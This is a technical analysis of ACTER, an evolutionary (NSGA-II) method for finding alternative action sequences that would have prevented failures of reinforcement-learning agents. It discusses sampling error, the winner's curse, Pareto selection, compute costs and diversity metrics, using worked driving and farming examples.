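Suppose the alternatives c1 to c6 from the previous section have the true certainties in the table below. An estimate from $N$ runs has a standard error, or typical size of error, of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the true certainty.

| Alternative | Brakes at step | True certainty | Standard error, N = 10 | Standard error, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
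| c2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| c3 | 4 and 5 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| c4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| c5 | 1, 4 and 5 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| c6 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

With ten runs each, the typical error for c2 is almost as large as the difference between c2 and c3, and c2 would score at least as well as c3 about 27% of the time. With a hundred runs each, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Smaller differences need far more runs. For example, c6 brakes one more time than c3 and gains 0.02 in certainty. For that gain to be twice its standard error, each alternative needs about 1,600 runs.

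The standard error is misleading when every run avoids the crash, which will happen for c3 in about a third of ten-run tests. Putting $\hat{p} = 1$ into the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were exact, but ten safe runs out of ten are compatible with a true certainty as low as 0.74 at the 95% confidence level.

Comparisons are more precise if all candidates face the same $N$ configurations, because each candidate then gets the same easy and difficult traffic. With a hundred separate runs each, the difference between c2 and c3 has a standard error of 0.053. If they share the configurations, and c3 is safe whenever c2 is, the standard error falls to 0.036. Achieving this with separate runs would take more than twice as many. In some of the disease models that Klein and colleagues tested, the saving in runs was more than tenfold. The saving depends on the random numbers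 going to the same events in each run, so the remedies for validity also help here.

### Why the best score is too high

ACTER's search compares many candidates and keeps those with the best scores, which favours candidates that scored well by chance. Suppose sixteen candidates all have a true certainty of 0.75 and each gets ten runs. The best score will average about 0.96. With a hundred runs each, it will still average about 0.83. This effect is called the winner's curse. It is also called the optimizer's curse, a term that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to Smith and Winkler (2006).

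*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a general rule for the size of this overestimate. If the errors are normally distributed and the candidates are equally good, the best of four will score on average 1.03 standard errors too high, and the best of sixteen 1.77. When the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Among c1 to c6, the true certainties vary about as much as the noise from ten runs, so by Hu and Tang's formula only about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. With a hundred runs, more than 90% is real.

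Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored better. When the models reused the same 16 test items, their final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

ACTER's evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, carries its best candidates over from each generation to the next. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn, 2025) points out that candidates that scored well by luck may stay among the best permanently if they are never scored again. In the example, c4 changes as many actions as c2, changes them earlier and has a lower true certainty, so there is no reason to prefer it on these scores. But when certainty is estimated from ten runs each, c4 scores higher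 than c2 about 30% of the time, and the search then keeps it.

Budszuhn and colleagues review several ways of using extra simulations to counter this. The algorithm can give every candidate more runs, but this wastes many runs on poor candidates. It can instead concentrate the extra runs on candidates that look good or whose scores vary most. It can also set aside some runs to retest the best candidates at the end.

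Retesting during the search does not always help. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) shows mathematically that some simple search methods do better if they keep each candidate's first score. Retesting may give a good candidate an unluckily low score, so that a worse one replaces it. Keeping the first scores helps these methods find good candidates, but it doesn't make the scores accurate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws a similar distinction for experiments that compare treatments, where a score can be good enough for choosing the winner but too high as a forecast of its results.

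The remedy for the figure that the developer sees is to simulate the finalists again with random numbers that the search never used, and to report only the new results. Hu and Tang found that rescoring on 64 unused items removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Simulated driving takes little enough compute to allow many more runs, and a thousand would reduce the standard error for c2 to 0.014.

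Gajcin and Dusparic do not mention running new simulations of the alternatives ACTER finally selects. ACTER selects for certainty, while the simpler methods they compare it with accept any valid alternative, so part of ACTER's reported lead in certainty may be selection bias.

### Fixed lists and policies that react

ACTER carries out the same list of actions in every fresh run. For c2, the list is faster, faster, idle, brake, idle. If the lorry brakes at step 2, the car still idles at step 3 and may run into it, although almost any driver would have braked. Such a crash is counted as a failure of c2 in its certainty of 0.75, but it has little to do with the advice to brake at step 4. On the farm, ACTER keeps watering the plant through a rainstorm if it is following a list drawn up for sunny weather. This may have contributed to the certainty of 0.0 for every method that found alternatives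 there, though a literal use of the "for all" formula might have too.

The developer could instead impose only the changed actions and let the policy choose the others:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^*_t & \text{if } t \text{ is a step at which the alternative differs} \\ \pi(s_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For c2, the car would have to brake at step 4, and the policy would choose its actions at steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, so it could respond if the lorry braked early. If the chance events are the same as in the failing run and the policy is deterministic, the car repeats its original actions at steps 1 to 3, so only its action at step 5 can differ from the fixed list.

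The explanation then means "if the car had braked at step 4 and otherwise driven as usual", which is closer to how people give each other advice. But the policy may react to the braking by accelerating at step 5, which could cause the crash that the braking was meant to prevent. The acceleration is also a second changed action, so the developer has to compute proximity and sparsity from what the car actually did.

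Even with a reactive policy, an instruction tied to step 4 can come at the wrong moment if the traffic develops differently. A rule such as "Brake when the gap falls below 20 metres" would carry over better to new circumstances, but the search would have to be over rules instead of lists of instructions tied to particular steps.

It seems best to report both figures. The fixed list shows exactly which actions would have prevented this crash, while the reactive version better indicates whether the advice is good. If c2 scores 0.75 as a fixed list and 0.90 with the policy reacting, most of its failures came from following the rest of the list regardless of what happened.

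### Averages, worst cases and errors in the simulator

An alternative with a high average success rate can still fail most of the time in some conditions. Suppose the weather is sunny in 70% of the simulated runs and rainy in 30%. A large increase in watering saves the plant in 95% of sunny runs and 20% of rainy ones, which gives a certainty of 0.725. A small increase saves it in 70% of runs in either weather, so its certainty is 0.70. The large increase is slightly better on average, but its success rate in the worst weather is far lower (20% rather than 70%).

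The worst case matters most when nobody knows how common each condition is. The large increase has the better average only if it rains in fewer than a third of runs. If it rains in 30% of simulated runs but the true figure is 40%, the large increase's certainty falls to 0.65 and the small increase is the better advice.

In its most extreme form, the worst case is the "for all" formula again. This is too strict for most purposes, because in heavy traffic some combination of other drivers' mistakes would usually make every list of actions fail, and every alternative would then score zero. It is more useful to group the runs by weather, or by how aggressively the other drivers behave, and report the lowest certainty of any group. Each group needs enough runs, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, just as the highest tends to be too high. With four groups of 25 runs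 each and a true certainty of 0.75 in every group, the lowest estimate will be about 0.66 on average.

More runs reduce sampling error but not errors in the simulator. Suppose half of c3's failures happen because the lorry brakes suddenly, and real lorries do this twice as often as simulated ones. The true certainty is then about 0.85, but 10,000 simulations will still give 0.90, with a standard error of only 0.003. A developer can gauge the possible error by repeating the estimate with different assumptions about how often drivers brake and how fast they react. If c3 scores between 0.80 and 0.93 across plausible assumptions, that range is more informative than a single figure with two decimal places, and the difference of 0.02 between c3 and c6 is too small to matter.

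## Searching for trade-offs with the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II

The smallest change that avoids a crash is often not the most reliable one. In the invented highway run, braking only on the last step (c1) has a certainty of 0.55. Braking on the last two steps (c3) raises this to 0.90 but changes twice as many actions. Recency can also conflict with certainty, because an earlier change gives the car more time to slow down. Gajcin and Dusparic expect people to disagree about the right balance. For example, some users might accept more risk in exchange for a smaller change. ACTER therefore looks for several alternatives with different balances and lets the user choose.

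### The trouble with a single score

The simplest approach would be to combine the objectives into one weighted score and look for the best total. Leaving recency aside, suppose each alternative gets the score

$$L = P + w\,(1 - \hat p),$$

where $P$ is proximity, $\hat p$ is certainty and lower scores are better. The weight $w$ determines how much certainty matters relative to proximity. If $w$ is below 1.33, the winner is c2, which brakes once, at step 4. Between 1.33 and 10 it is c3, and above 10 it is c6, which brakes on the last three steps.

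Gajcin and Dusparic object that somebody has to tune the weights, and that each run produces only one alternative, so a varied set requires many runs with different weights. The choice between c2 and c3 depends on whether $w$ is 1 or 2, which is hard to decide in advance. In an earlier tree-search algorithm, Gajcin gave all three objectives a weight of 1, which is as arbitrary as any other choice.

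A weighted sum also misses some good compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose c3 had a certainty of 0.80 instead of 0.90. It would still be a reasonable middle option between c2 (one change, 0.75) and c6 (three changes, 0.92). For c3 to beat c2, its extra 0.05 of certainty must outweigh 0.2 of proximity, which requires $w > 4$. For c3 to beat c6, 0.12 of certainty must count for less than 0.2 of proximity, which requires $w < 1.67$. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects c3.

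On a graph of the two objectives, c3 would lie on the wrong side of the straight line between c2 and c6. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such points unsupported and notes that they can occur whenever the options are discrete, as lists of driving actions are. If the whole curve of best compromises bends the wrong way, a weighted sum finds only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows. A weighted sum also lets a gain on one objective offset any loss on another, a property that *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls fully compensatory. A very small change could therefore score best even if it rarely prevented the crash.

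A developer with hundreds of crashes to review may still want just one alternative for each. In that case, it seems better to set a minimum certainty and look for the smallest change that reaches it. With a minimum of 0.78, this rule selects c3 even in the version where no weight could select it.

### Dominance and the origins of NSGA-II

Candidates can also be compared without weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, c2 dominates c4, which also changes one action but does so earlier and has lower certainty. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

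*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II to find such a front in a single run. NSGA-II is an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of candidates, produces new ones by combining and randomly altering the old ones, and repeats this with the best of both. It sorts candidates faster than its predecessor, NSGA, which could also lose good candidates from one generation to the next. NSGA-II prevents this by selecting from the old and new candidates together. NSGA also required the user to set a distance within which candidates counted as too similar, which NSGA-II replaces with an automatic measure called crowding distance.

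Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, applied NSGA-II to counterfactuals for ordinary prediction models, such as one that refuses a loan. Their method, MOC, has four objectives: reaching the desired prediction, staying close to the original case, changing few features and remaining realistic. ACTER applies the same idea to lists of actions. Refoyo and Luengo (2025) used NSGA-II to explain classifiers of multivariate time series, such as recordings from several sensors at once. One of their objectives is contiguity, which favours changes that are next to each other. ACTER's scores don't measure contiguity.

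### How ACTER searches

ACTER begins with a population of $N$ action lists and then repeats the remaining steps for $G$ generations:

1. **Create the first population.** ACTER makes copies of the failing sequence and changes some of their actions at random, so that the search starts close to the original run.
2. **Select parents.** In Deb and colleagues' version, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one, then does the same for the other parent.
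3. **Recombine.** The algorithm joins part of one parent to part of the other.
4. **Mutate.** It changes a few of the child's actions at random.
5. **Simulate.** ACTER runs each child to test its validity and estimate its certainty. The other three scores need no simulation.
6. **Sort.** It puts parents and children together and sorts them by dominance.
7. **Choose the survivors.** It keeps the best $N$ as the next population.

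The invented run shows how recombination can find a better candidate. The list for c2 is faster, faster, idle, brake, idle, and the list for c1 is faster, faster, idle, faster, brake. Single-point crossover, one of the operators that Deb and colleagues used, cuts both lists at the same place and swaps the ends. If it cuts after step 4, one child gets the first four actions of c2 and the last action of c1, which makes it c3. The other child is the original failing run.

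Mutation can then turn c3 into c6 by replacing the idle action at step 3 with braking. If each of the five actions has a one-in-five chance of changing to one of the other four, this exact mutation happens in about 2% of c3's children. A search with few generations may well miss it.

The chance of changing each action in the first population also needs to be set carefully. If it were one in five, a third of the copies would stay unchanged, so about 16 members of a population of 50 would be identical to the failing run.

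ACTER treats validity as a constraint, while MOC treats the corresponding requirement as one of several objectives. *MCD* (2023), which describes another multi-objective counterfactual search, points out that NSGA-II can enforce hard constraints but MOC does not distinguish them from soft ones. Deb and colleagues enforce hard constraints with three rules. A candidate that satisfies the constraints ranks above one that does not. If two candidates both violate them, the one with the smaller violation ranks higher. If both satisfy them, ordinary dominance applies. Any list that avoids the crash therefore ranks above any list that ends in it, however small the change in the list that crashes.

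### Which candidates survive

Suppose c1 to c6 are all valid and make up the combined population of parents and children. The objectives are proximity, recency and certainty. We leave out sparsity for now because on the highway it gives the same ranking of candidates as proximity.

| Alternative | Brakes at step | Proximity | Recency | Certainty | Dominated by | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
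| c1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.55 | none | 1 |
| c2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.75 | none | 1 |
| c3 | 4 and 5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.90 | none | 1 |
| c4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.70 | c2 | 2 |
| c5 | 1, 4 and 5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.88 | c3, c6 | 2 |
| c6 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.92 | none | 1 |

For each candidate, NSGA-II counts how many others dominate it. Those with a count of zero, here c1, c2, c3 and c6, form the first front. The algorithm then sets this front aside and subtracts its members from the counts of the candidates they dominate. The counts of c4 and c5 fall to zero, so they form the second front. In a larger population, the algorithm repeats this step until every candidate has a front.

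NSGA-II fills the next population with whole fronts, starting with the best, until the next front no longer fits. It then chooses among the members of that front by crowding distance, which measures how far a candidate's scores lie from those of its neighbours. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the front by score, takes the gap between the candidates on either side, and divides it by the range of scores on the front. The crowding distance is the sum of these shares:

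$$d(c) = \sum_{m} \frac{f_m(\text{next higher}) - f_m(\text{next lower})}{f_m^{\max} - f_m^{\min}},$$

where $f_m$ is the score on objective $m$. The candidates at the two ends of any objective get an infinite distance, so they always come first.

| Alternative | Proximity | Recency | Certainty | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | end | end | end | infinite |
| c2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
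| c3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 2.26 |
| c6 | end | end | end | infinite |

For example, c2's neighbours on certainty are c1 (0.55) and c3 (0.90). The gap between them, 0.35, is 95% of the range from 0.55 to 0.92.

If only three places remain, NSGA-II keeps c1, c3 and c6 and drops c2, even though c2 avoids the crash three times out of four with a single change and many users might prefer it to all the others. Crowding distance measures how different a candidate is from its neighbours, not how good a compromise it is. NSGA-II keeps c6 because it has the highest certainty, although c6 needs a third braking step to gain 0.02 over c3.

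Another way to value a candidate is by how much its removal would reduce the hypervolume, which is the volume of score space that the front dominates, measured from a chosen worst point. With the worst point at a proximity and recency of 1 and a certainty of 0, removing c2 would reduce this volume by 0.043, removing c3 by 0.036, and removing c6 by only 0.005. On this measure c6 is the one to drop, which seems closer to what most people would choose.

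Even the choice between c2 and c3 depends on how the sorting procedure breaks a tie, because c1 and c2 have the same proximity. The table assumes that it puts c1 first. If it puts c2 first, c2 counts as an end and gets an infinite distance, so NSGA-II drops c3 instead. Ties like this are common on the highway, where proximity can take only five values above zero.

This loss of good candidates is easy to prevent. MOC returns every distinct nondominated candidate from all generations, so one that drops out of the breeding population can still reach the user (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023, *counterfactuals*). Gajcin's later algorithms also collect valid results throughout the search and select the front at the end. ACTER could do the same with almost no extra computation, since it has already simulated the candidates.

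The algorithm printed in *ACTER* contains a mistake at the point where it fills the next population. It starts with the first front but never moves on to the second. The loop should read:

```
l = 1
while |P| + |F_l| <= N:
    add every member of F_l to P
    l = l + 1
```

Here `P` is the next population and `F_l` is front number `l`. The last line is missing from the paper and from Gajcin's thesis, but Deb and colleagues include it. Without it, the program would keep adding the same front, so a population of 50 with a first front of 10 candidates would never fill. The mistake is probably only in the printed version, since a program stuck in this loop could not have produced the published results.

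### Settings and simulation cost

Gajcin and Dusparic ran ACTER with the following settings:

| | Highway | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | 50 | 100 |
| Generations | 5 | 10 |
| Window | 5 actions | 10 actions |
| Failures to explain | 247 | 62 |

If the search evaluates the first population and one set of children per generation, it tries at most 300 candidates for each crash and 1,100 for each dead plant. Deb and colleagues allowed 25,000 evaluations in their main experiments, but their test problems were formulas that a computer evaluates almost instantly. Nearly all of ACTER's running time is simulation. Comparing 100 candidates on four objectives takes at most some tens of thousands of simple operations per generation, which is negligible compared with simulating several minutes of driving.

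The number of simulated steps for one failure is roughly

$$N\,(G+1)\,(1+M)\,k,$$

where $M$ is the number of runs used to estimate certainty and the extra 1 is the validity test. With $M = 10$, as in Gajcin's later algorithms, one crash requires 300 × 11 × 5 = 16,500 steps. In Gajcin's measurements, ten actions in the highway simulator took 0.595 seconds, so the search would take about 16 minutes per crash, or 67 hours for all 247. One farm failure requires 121,000 steps, but the farm simulator is some 36 times faster and would need only about three and a half minutes.

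These are rough estimates. For one of Gajcin's later algorithms, which also uses NSGA-II, the same calculation gives 30 minutes per highway query and 50 seconds per farm query, but the measured times were about 7.5 minutes and 84 seconds. The highway estimate may be too high because some runs crash and end early.

Estimating certainty takes up most of the computing time. With 100 runs per candidate instead of 10, the search for a single crash would take about two and a half hours. A developer can save time by testing validity first and estimating certainty only for candidates that pass. If a third of the 300 candidates are valid, this reduces the number of runs from 3,300 to 1,300, with 10 runs per estimate. Storing the results for each list also helps, because crossover often produces the same list again.

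### Trying every possible list

Gajcin dismisses exhaustive search as too slow even for small environments, partly because the same action can lead to different states depending on chance. But this reason does not apply to the validity test, which needs only one run per list. Testing all 3,125 lists for a highway crash therefore takes 3,125 runs, fewer than the 3,300 estimated above.

Trying every list takes even less time if the simulator saves its state after every step. Many lists begin with the same actions, so the developer can simulate each shared beginning only once. That makes 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 steps, which take about four minutes at Gajcin's measured speed. For the highway experiments, finding every valid alternative would have been quicker than running the evolutionary search.

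Finding the exact front also requires certainty estimates for the valid lists. If a third of all lists are valid, running each valid list ten times would take about 50 minutes per crash. A developer would not do this for every crash, but could do it for a sample. This would measure how often ACTER finds a valid alternative when one exists, and how much of the true front it finds.

On the highway, the true front contains at most 25 different sets of scores. Proximity, sparsity and recency depend only on the number of changed steps and their total distance from the crash, and these two numbers have just 25 possible combinations. If two alternatives share a combination, the one with the higher certainty dominates the other. A population of 50 can therefore hold every set of scores on the front, as long as duplicates don't take up the places.

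The closest alternatives are even fewer, with 20 lists that change one action and 160 that change two. A developer could test all 180 with less computation than ACTER's 300 candidates require. ACTER's highway alternatives changed 1.5 actions on average, which suggests that most of them are among these 180.

These numbers also make ACTER's high success rate on the highway less impressive. If only 1% of all lists avoided a particular crash, 300 lists picked at random would still include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Gajcin and Dusparic compared ACTER with methods that change a single action, but not with a random search that tries the same number of candidates. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the evolutionary part of the algorithm helps to find valid alternatives. It may help more with finding close and reliable ones.

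Enumeration fails for long windows because each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by five. With ten steps, the highway simulator would need more than eight days for a single crash, even if it simulated shared beginnings only once. On the farm, the amount of water can vary continuously, so the possible sequences can't all be listed. Even allowing only whole litres would leave eleven actions per step and about 26 billion ten-step sequences.

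A developer could check whether an evolutionary search has missed a simple alternative by testing every list that changes only a few actions. In a highway window of ten steps, 8,440 lists change at most three actions, and testing them all would take less than an hour and a half. This check wouldn't cover failures that need many small adjustments, such as slightly less water every day.

### How the search can go wrong

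Duplicated objectives distort the choice of survivors. Adding sparsity to the example raises the crowding distance of c2 from 1.85 to 2.35 and that of c3 from 2.26 to 3.26, so the difference between them more than doubles without any new information. A developer can detect the problem by checking whether two objectives rank all candidates in the same order, and fix it by removing one. On the farm, proximity and sparsity differ, so both are worth keeping.

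An objective can also contribute nothing to the search if all candidates score the same on it. ACTER's farm alternatives had an average certainty of 0.0. If the other candidates also scored zero, certainty could not distinguish between them, and the search was only looking for valid alternatives close to the failing run. Crowding distance can also magnify noise in the certainty estimates, because it divides by the range of scores on the front. If all the estimates lie between 0.90 and 0.92, that range counts as much as the full range of any other objective. One sign of too much noise is that the front changes considerably when the developer simulates the same candidates again with new random numbers.

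If none of the starting candidates avoids the crash, the search can only find a valid list by chance. Validity in ACTER is a yes-or-no test, so all failing candidates violate the constraint equally. A car that hits the lorry at full speed ranks no worse than one that barely touches it, so the ranking does not steer the search towards more braking. If only 3 of the 3,125 lists are valid, 300 random candidates miss all of them about 75% of the time. This may explain some of the highway crashes for which ACTER found no alternative.

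The developer can detect this by counting the valid candidates in each generation. A graded measure of failure would help, such as the speed of the collision (zero if there is none). When comparing two invalid candidates, NSGA-II would then favour the one with the slower collision, which would lead the search towards candidates that avoid collisions. MOC already uses a similar measure, the distance between a prediction and the desired one.

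A search can also settle on one kind of solution too early. Suppose braking on the last two steps avoids a crash fairly reliably, but slowing down at step 2 and moving right at step 3 works better. If neither change works alone, the search discards candidates with only one of them, and variations on braking fill the population. Deb and colleagues saw NSGA-II get stuck in a comparable way on a test problem with about 800 billion local fronts, which are sets of solutions that small changes cannot improve. The solutions it found were well spread out, so variety in the scores does not prove that the search has found the best front. NSGA-II reached the true front when Deb and colleagues allowed larger mutations.

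With only five generations, it is hard to tell whether a search has finished or was stopped too early. The R package by Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues can stop the search when the hypervolume has not grown for a set number of generations, which is more informative than a fixed limit. But hypervolume also stops growing when the search is stuck, so the developer should repeat the search from several starting populations. If the repeats find different fronts, at least some of them are incomplete.

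Dominance becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. A developer might want to add passenger comfort, fuel use and distance from other vehicles to ACTER's four objectives. For two random candidates with independent scores, the chance that one dominates the other is 50% with two objectives, 12.5% with four and less than 2% with seven. Among 100 such candidates, the first front would contain about 5 with two objectives and 28 with four. When nearly every candidate is in the first front from the start, NSGA-II selects almost entirely by crowding distance, which favours extremes such as a list in which every action is changed.

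Objectives that wouldn't change someone's choice are best turned into constraints, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles. Some algorithms are also designed for many objectives. NSGA-III, for example, replaces crowding distance with reference directions spread across the space of scores, to keep candidates near each one. CONFETTI's *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series* uses it to find changes that are sparse, realistic and likely to make the classifier more confident in the new answer. ACTER's highway task has only three distinct objectives, so NSGA-II should be adequate. Removing the duplicate objective and testing more candidates would probably help more than changing the algorithm.

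## Producing and measuring a diverse set of alternatives

ACTER offers several alternatives partly because people may prefer different manoeuvres. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a driver in a rush, who might prefer changing lanes to braking. A more cautious driver might prefer to brake.

Alternatives can differ in what the car does, such as braking or moving right, or in how they balance a small change against reliability. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction for ordinary prediction models. Of the 33 methods in its overview, only six aim for different actions, while most spread the examples out in the space of input values. Laugel and colleagues argue that users should be able to observe the differences between alternatives. A driver who watches two simulated runs can see that one car brakes and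 the other changes lane, but not that one manoeuvre works in 75% of traffic and the other in 90%. An explanation that offers different trade-offs therefore has to state how reliable each alternative is.

### How a lane change gets lost

NSGA-II spreads candidates by their scores, but this doesn't guarantee that they include different manoeuvres or a useful number of them. Suppose the invented highway run also has two alternatives in which the car moves right, at the last step in r5 and one step earlier in r4. The table compares them with braking at the same steps.

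| Alternative | Change | Proximity | Recency | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | brakes at step 5 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| r5 | moves right at step 5 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| c2 | brakes at step 4 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| r4 | moves right at step 4 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Because c1 dominates r5 and c2 dominates r4, both lane changes drop out of the first front, leaving only four ways of braking (c1, c2, c3 and c6). *Mapping the Fitness Landscape* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of NSGA-II and similar algorithms, which can converge on a few kinds of solution even when the scores look well spread. If r4 and c2 had the same certainty, neither would dominate the other, but crowding distance would still treat them as near-duplicates because it compares only scores.

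Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020), in *A Review of Evolutionary Multi-modal Multi-objective Optimization*, give an example from space mission design. One launch plan narrowly dominates another, scoring 0.462 and 1001.7 against 0.463 and 1005.3, where lower is better. But their launch dates are 440 days apart, and a planner would want to know about both in case the first became impossible. They therefore count two solutions as equivalent if their scores differ by no more than a tolerance set by the user. In the highway example, a tolerance of 0.05 in certainty would keep r4, which seems sensible because the difference of 0.03 between c2 and r4 is much smaller than the typical error of a ten-run estimate.

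Another approach is to spread candidates in the space of inputs as well as scores. Omni-optimizer, an extension of NSGA-II that Tanabe and Ishibuchi review, calculates one crowding distance from the candidates' scores and another from their inputs. A candidate with an above-average distance in either space gets the larger of the two, and any other candidate gets the smaller. MOC, the NSGA-II method for ordinary prediction models, also measures crowding in both spaces. Spreading candidates only by their inputs reduces the variety of scores, according to *Decomposition in Decision and Objective Space for Multi-Modal Multi-Objective Optimization* (2020).

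Changing the crowding distance would not be enough to keep r4, because r4 would still be in the second front. It also does not guarantee variety. In a loan example from Dandl and colleagues, MOC returned 40 valid counterfactuals, all of which lowered the credit amount.

### ACTER's three diversity metrics

Gajcin and Dusparic measure diversity in three ways:

- **Set size**, which they call coverage, is the average number of alternatives per failure.
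- **Action diversity** adds up the distances between the alternatives for each failure, then averages these totals over all failures. For discrete actions, the distance between two lists is the share of steps at which they differ.
- **Counterfactual property diversity** does the same with differences in the scores, such as proximity and certainty. It squares each difference and adds up the squares.

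The text describes action diversity as an average distance, but the printed formula never divides by the number of pairs. Two alternatives form one pair, four form six and ten form 45, so larger sets get higher totals even if their members are no more varied. For a failure with $m$ alternatives, the corrected average is

$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Dist}(A^*_i, A^*_j).$$

Property diversity needs the same correction, with the squared score differences in place of $\mathrm{Dist}$. A failure with only one alternative has no pairs, so it is best to leave it out of both averages and report the number of such failures. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) already divided by the number of pairs. Gajcin's later metric for the RACCER algorithms compares states instead of actions, but it divides by the number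 of alternatives, so it still favours large sets.

Averaging does not settle what counts as different. The table below shows both versions of action diversity for three sets from the invented run.

| Set | What the car does | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, r5 | brakes, or moves right | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c1, c6 | brakes once, or three times | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| c1, c2, c3, c6 | brakes in four ways | 1.8 | 0.3 |

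c1 and c6 both only brake, but they differ at steps 3 and 4, so their distance is 0.4. Braking at the last step and changing lane at the last step differ at only one step, so their distance is 0.2. Both versions therefore give two ways of braking a higher diversity score than two different manoeuvres. With the uncorrected total, the four ways of braking score nine times as high as the choice between braking and changing lane.

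On the highway, property diversity also counts closeness twice, through proximity and sparsity. Its value depends heavily on how sparsity is measured. For c1 and c6, it is 4.41 if sparsity is a count of changed actions, as in its definition, with sparsity contributing 4. It is 0.57 if sparsity is a share of the window, as in the published results. Property diversity can also increase without giving the user a real choice. For example, the scores of r4 and c2 differ only in certainty, so on these scores everyone should prefer c2. The reason to offer r4 is that it is a different manoeuvre, which property diversity does not measure.

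### Comparing manoeuvres or visited states

A developer could instead compare alternatives by what the car does relative to the failing run, using labels such as "slower", "faster", "further left" and "further right". The braking alternatives are then all "slower", with a distance of 0 from each other, while r5 is "further right", with a distance of 1 from all of them. An alternative that brakes and then moves right has both labels, and its distance from plain braking could be the share of labels they don't have in common, here one out of two, or 0.5. The labels should come from the simulated run, so that instructions with no effect don't count as manoeuvres.

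Comparing visited states requires no labels, but it may not separate the manoeuvres as intended. Suppose each braking action reduces the car's speed by 5 metres per second and each accelerating action increases it by 5. At the end of the window, c6 is 15 metres per second slower than c1, which is a distance of 0.75 with a speed range of 20. The car in r5 is 5 metres per second faster than c1 and one lane away, a third of the maximum lane difference on a four-lane road, so its distance from c1 is about 0.58. The two ways of braking are again further apart than c1 and r5.

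That result may be right, since a gentle slowdown and an emergency stop feel very different to a passenger. Comparing states works well if the amount of braking matters, and comparing labels works better if the question is whether the car could have done something else entirely. Either comparison should leave out the other vehicles, because one early change can alter the whole traffic pattern and make two similar manoeuvres look very different.

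A threshold can make the result easier to interpret. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists one such measure, which counts the pairs that are further apart than a set distance. But the count has the same faults as the distance it uses. For example, with mismatched steps as the distance and a threshold of 0.3, c1 and c6 count as different but c1 and r5 do not.

### ACTER's diversity scores

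In the 2024 experiments, ACTER had the highest score on all three metrics in both tasks. The highway results are as follows, with the five simpler methods described by where they change an action:

| Method | Crashes avoided | Set size | Action diversity | Property diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the choice matters most (HIGHLIGHTS) | 23% | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Where the agent is most certain | 15% | 1.72 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
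| Where the agent is least certain | 53% | 1.46 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| At a local low point | 20% | 1.53 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| At a local high point | 44% | 1.23 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| ACTER | 89% | 2.36 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The published average set sizes seem to leave out crashes for which a method found no alternatives. HIGHLIGHTS selects one action, which has only four possible replacements. If it succeeds for 23% of crashes, its average over all crashes can't exceed 0.92, yet the published figure is 1.30. Over all crashes, ACTER averages about 2.1 alternatives and HIGHLIGHTS about 0.3, so the published set sizes understate ACTER's advantage.

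ACTER's higher action diversity score, 0.37 against 0.10 for HIGHLIGHTS, overstates how much more varied its alternatives are. Each alternative is a list of five actions, so two different alternatives are at least 0.20 apart, the distance when they differ at one step. Any two HIGHLIGHTS alternatives for the same crash differ at exactly one step. HIGHLIGHTS sets have an average size of 1.30, so at most 30% of them contain more than one alternative, and a true average that counts single alternatives as zero could be at most 0.06. The published 0.10 must therefore be a total over the pairs in each set. ACTER's sets have an average size of 2.36 and so contain at least 1.72 pairs on average. If its 0.37 is also a total, two ACTER alternatives for the same crash differ by at most about 0.22 on average. They would then typically be only one action apart, and nearly all of ACTER's lead in action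 diversity would come from having larger sets. That one action may be the difference between braking and changing lane, or between one braking step and two.

In the farm environment, ACTER found an average of 2.04 alternatives per failure, but their action diversity was only 0.09. Gajcin and Dusparic explain that the plant often died because the agent did not harvest it in time, so the remedy was usually to harvest sooner. The simpler methods never returned more than one alternative, so their diversity was zero by definition.

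### Few remedies or a weak search

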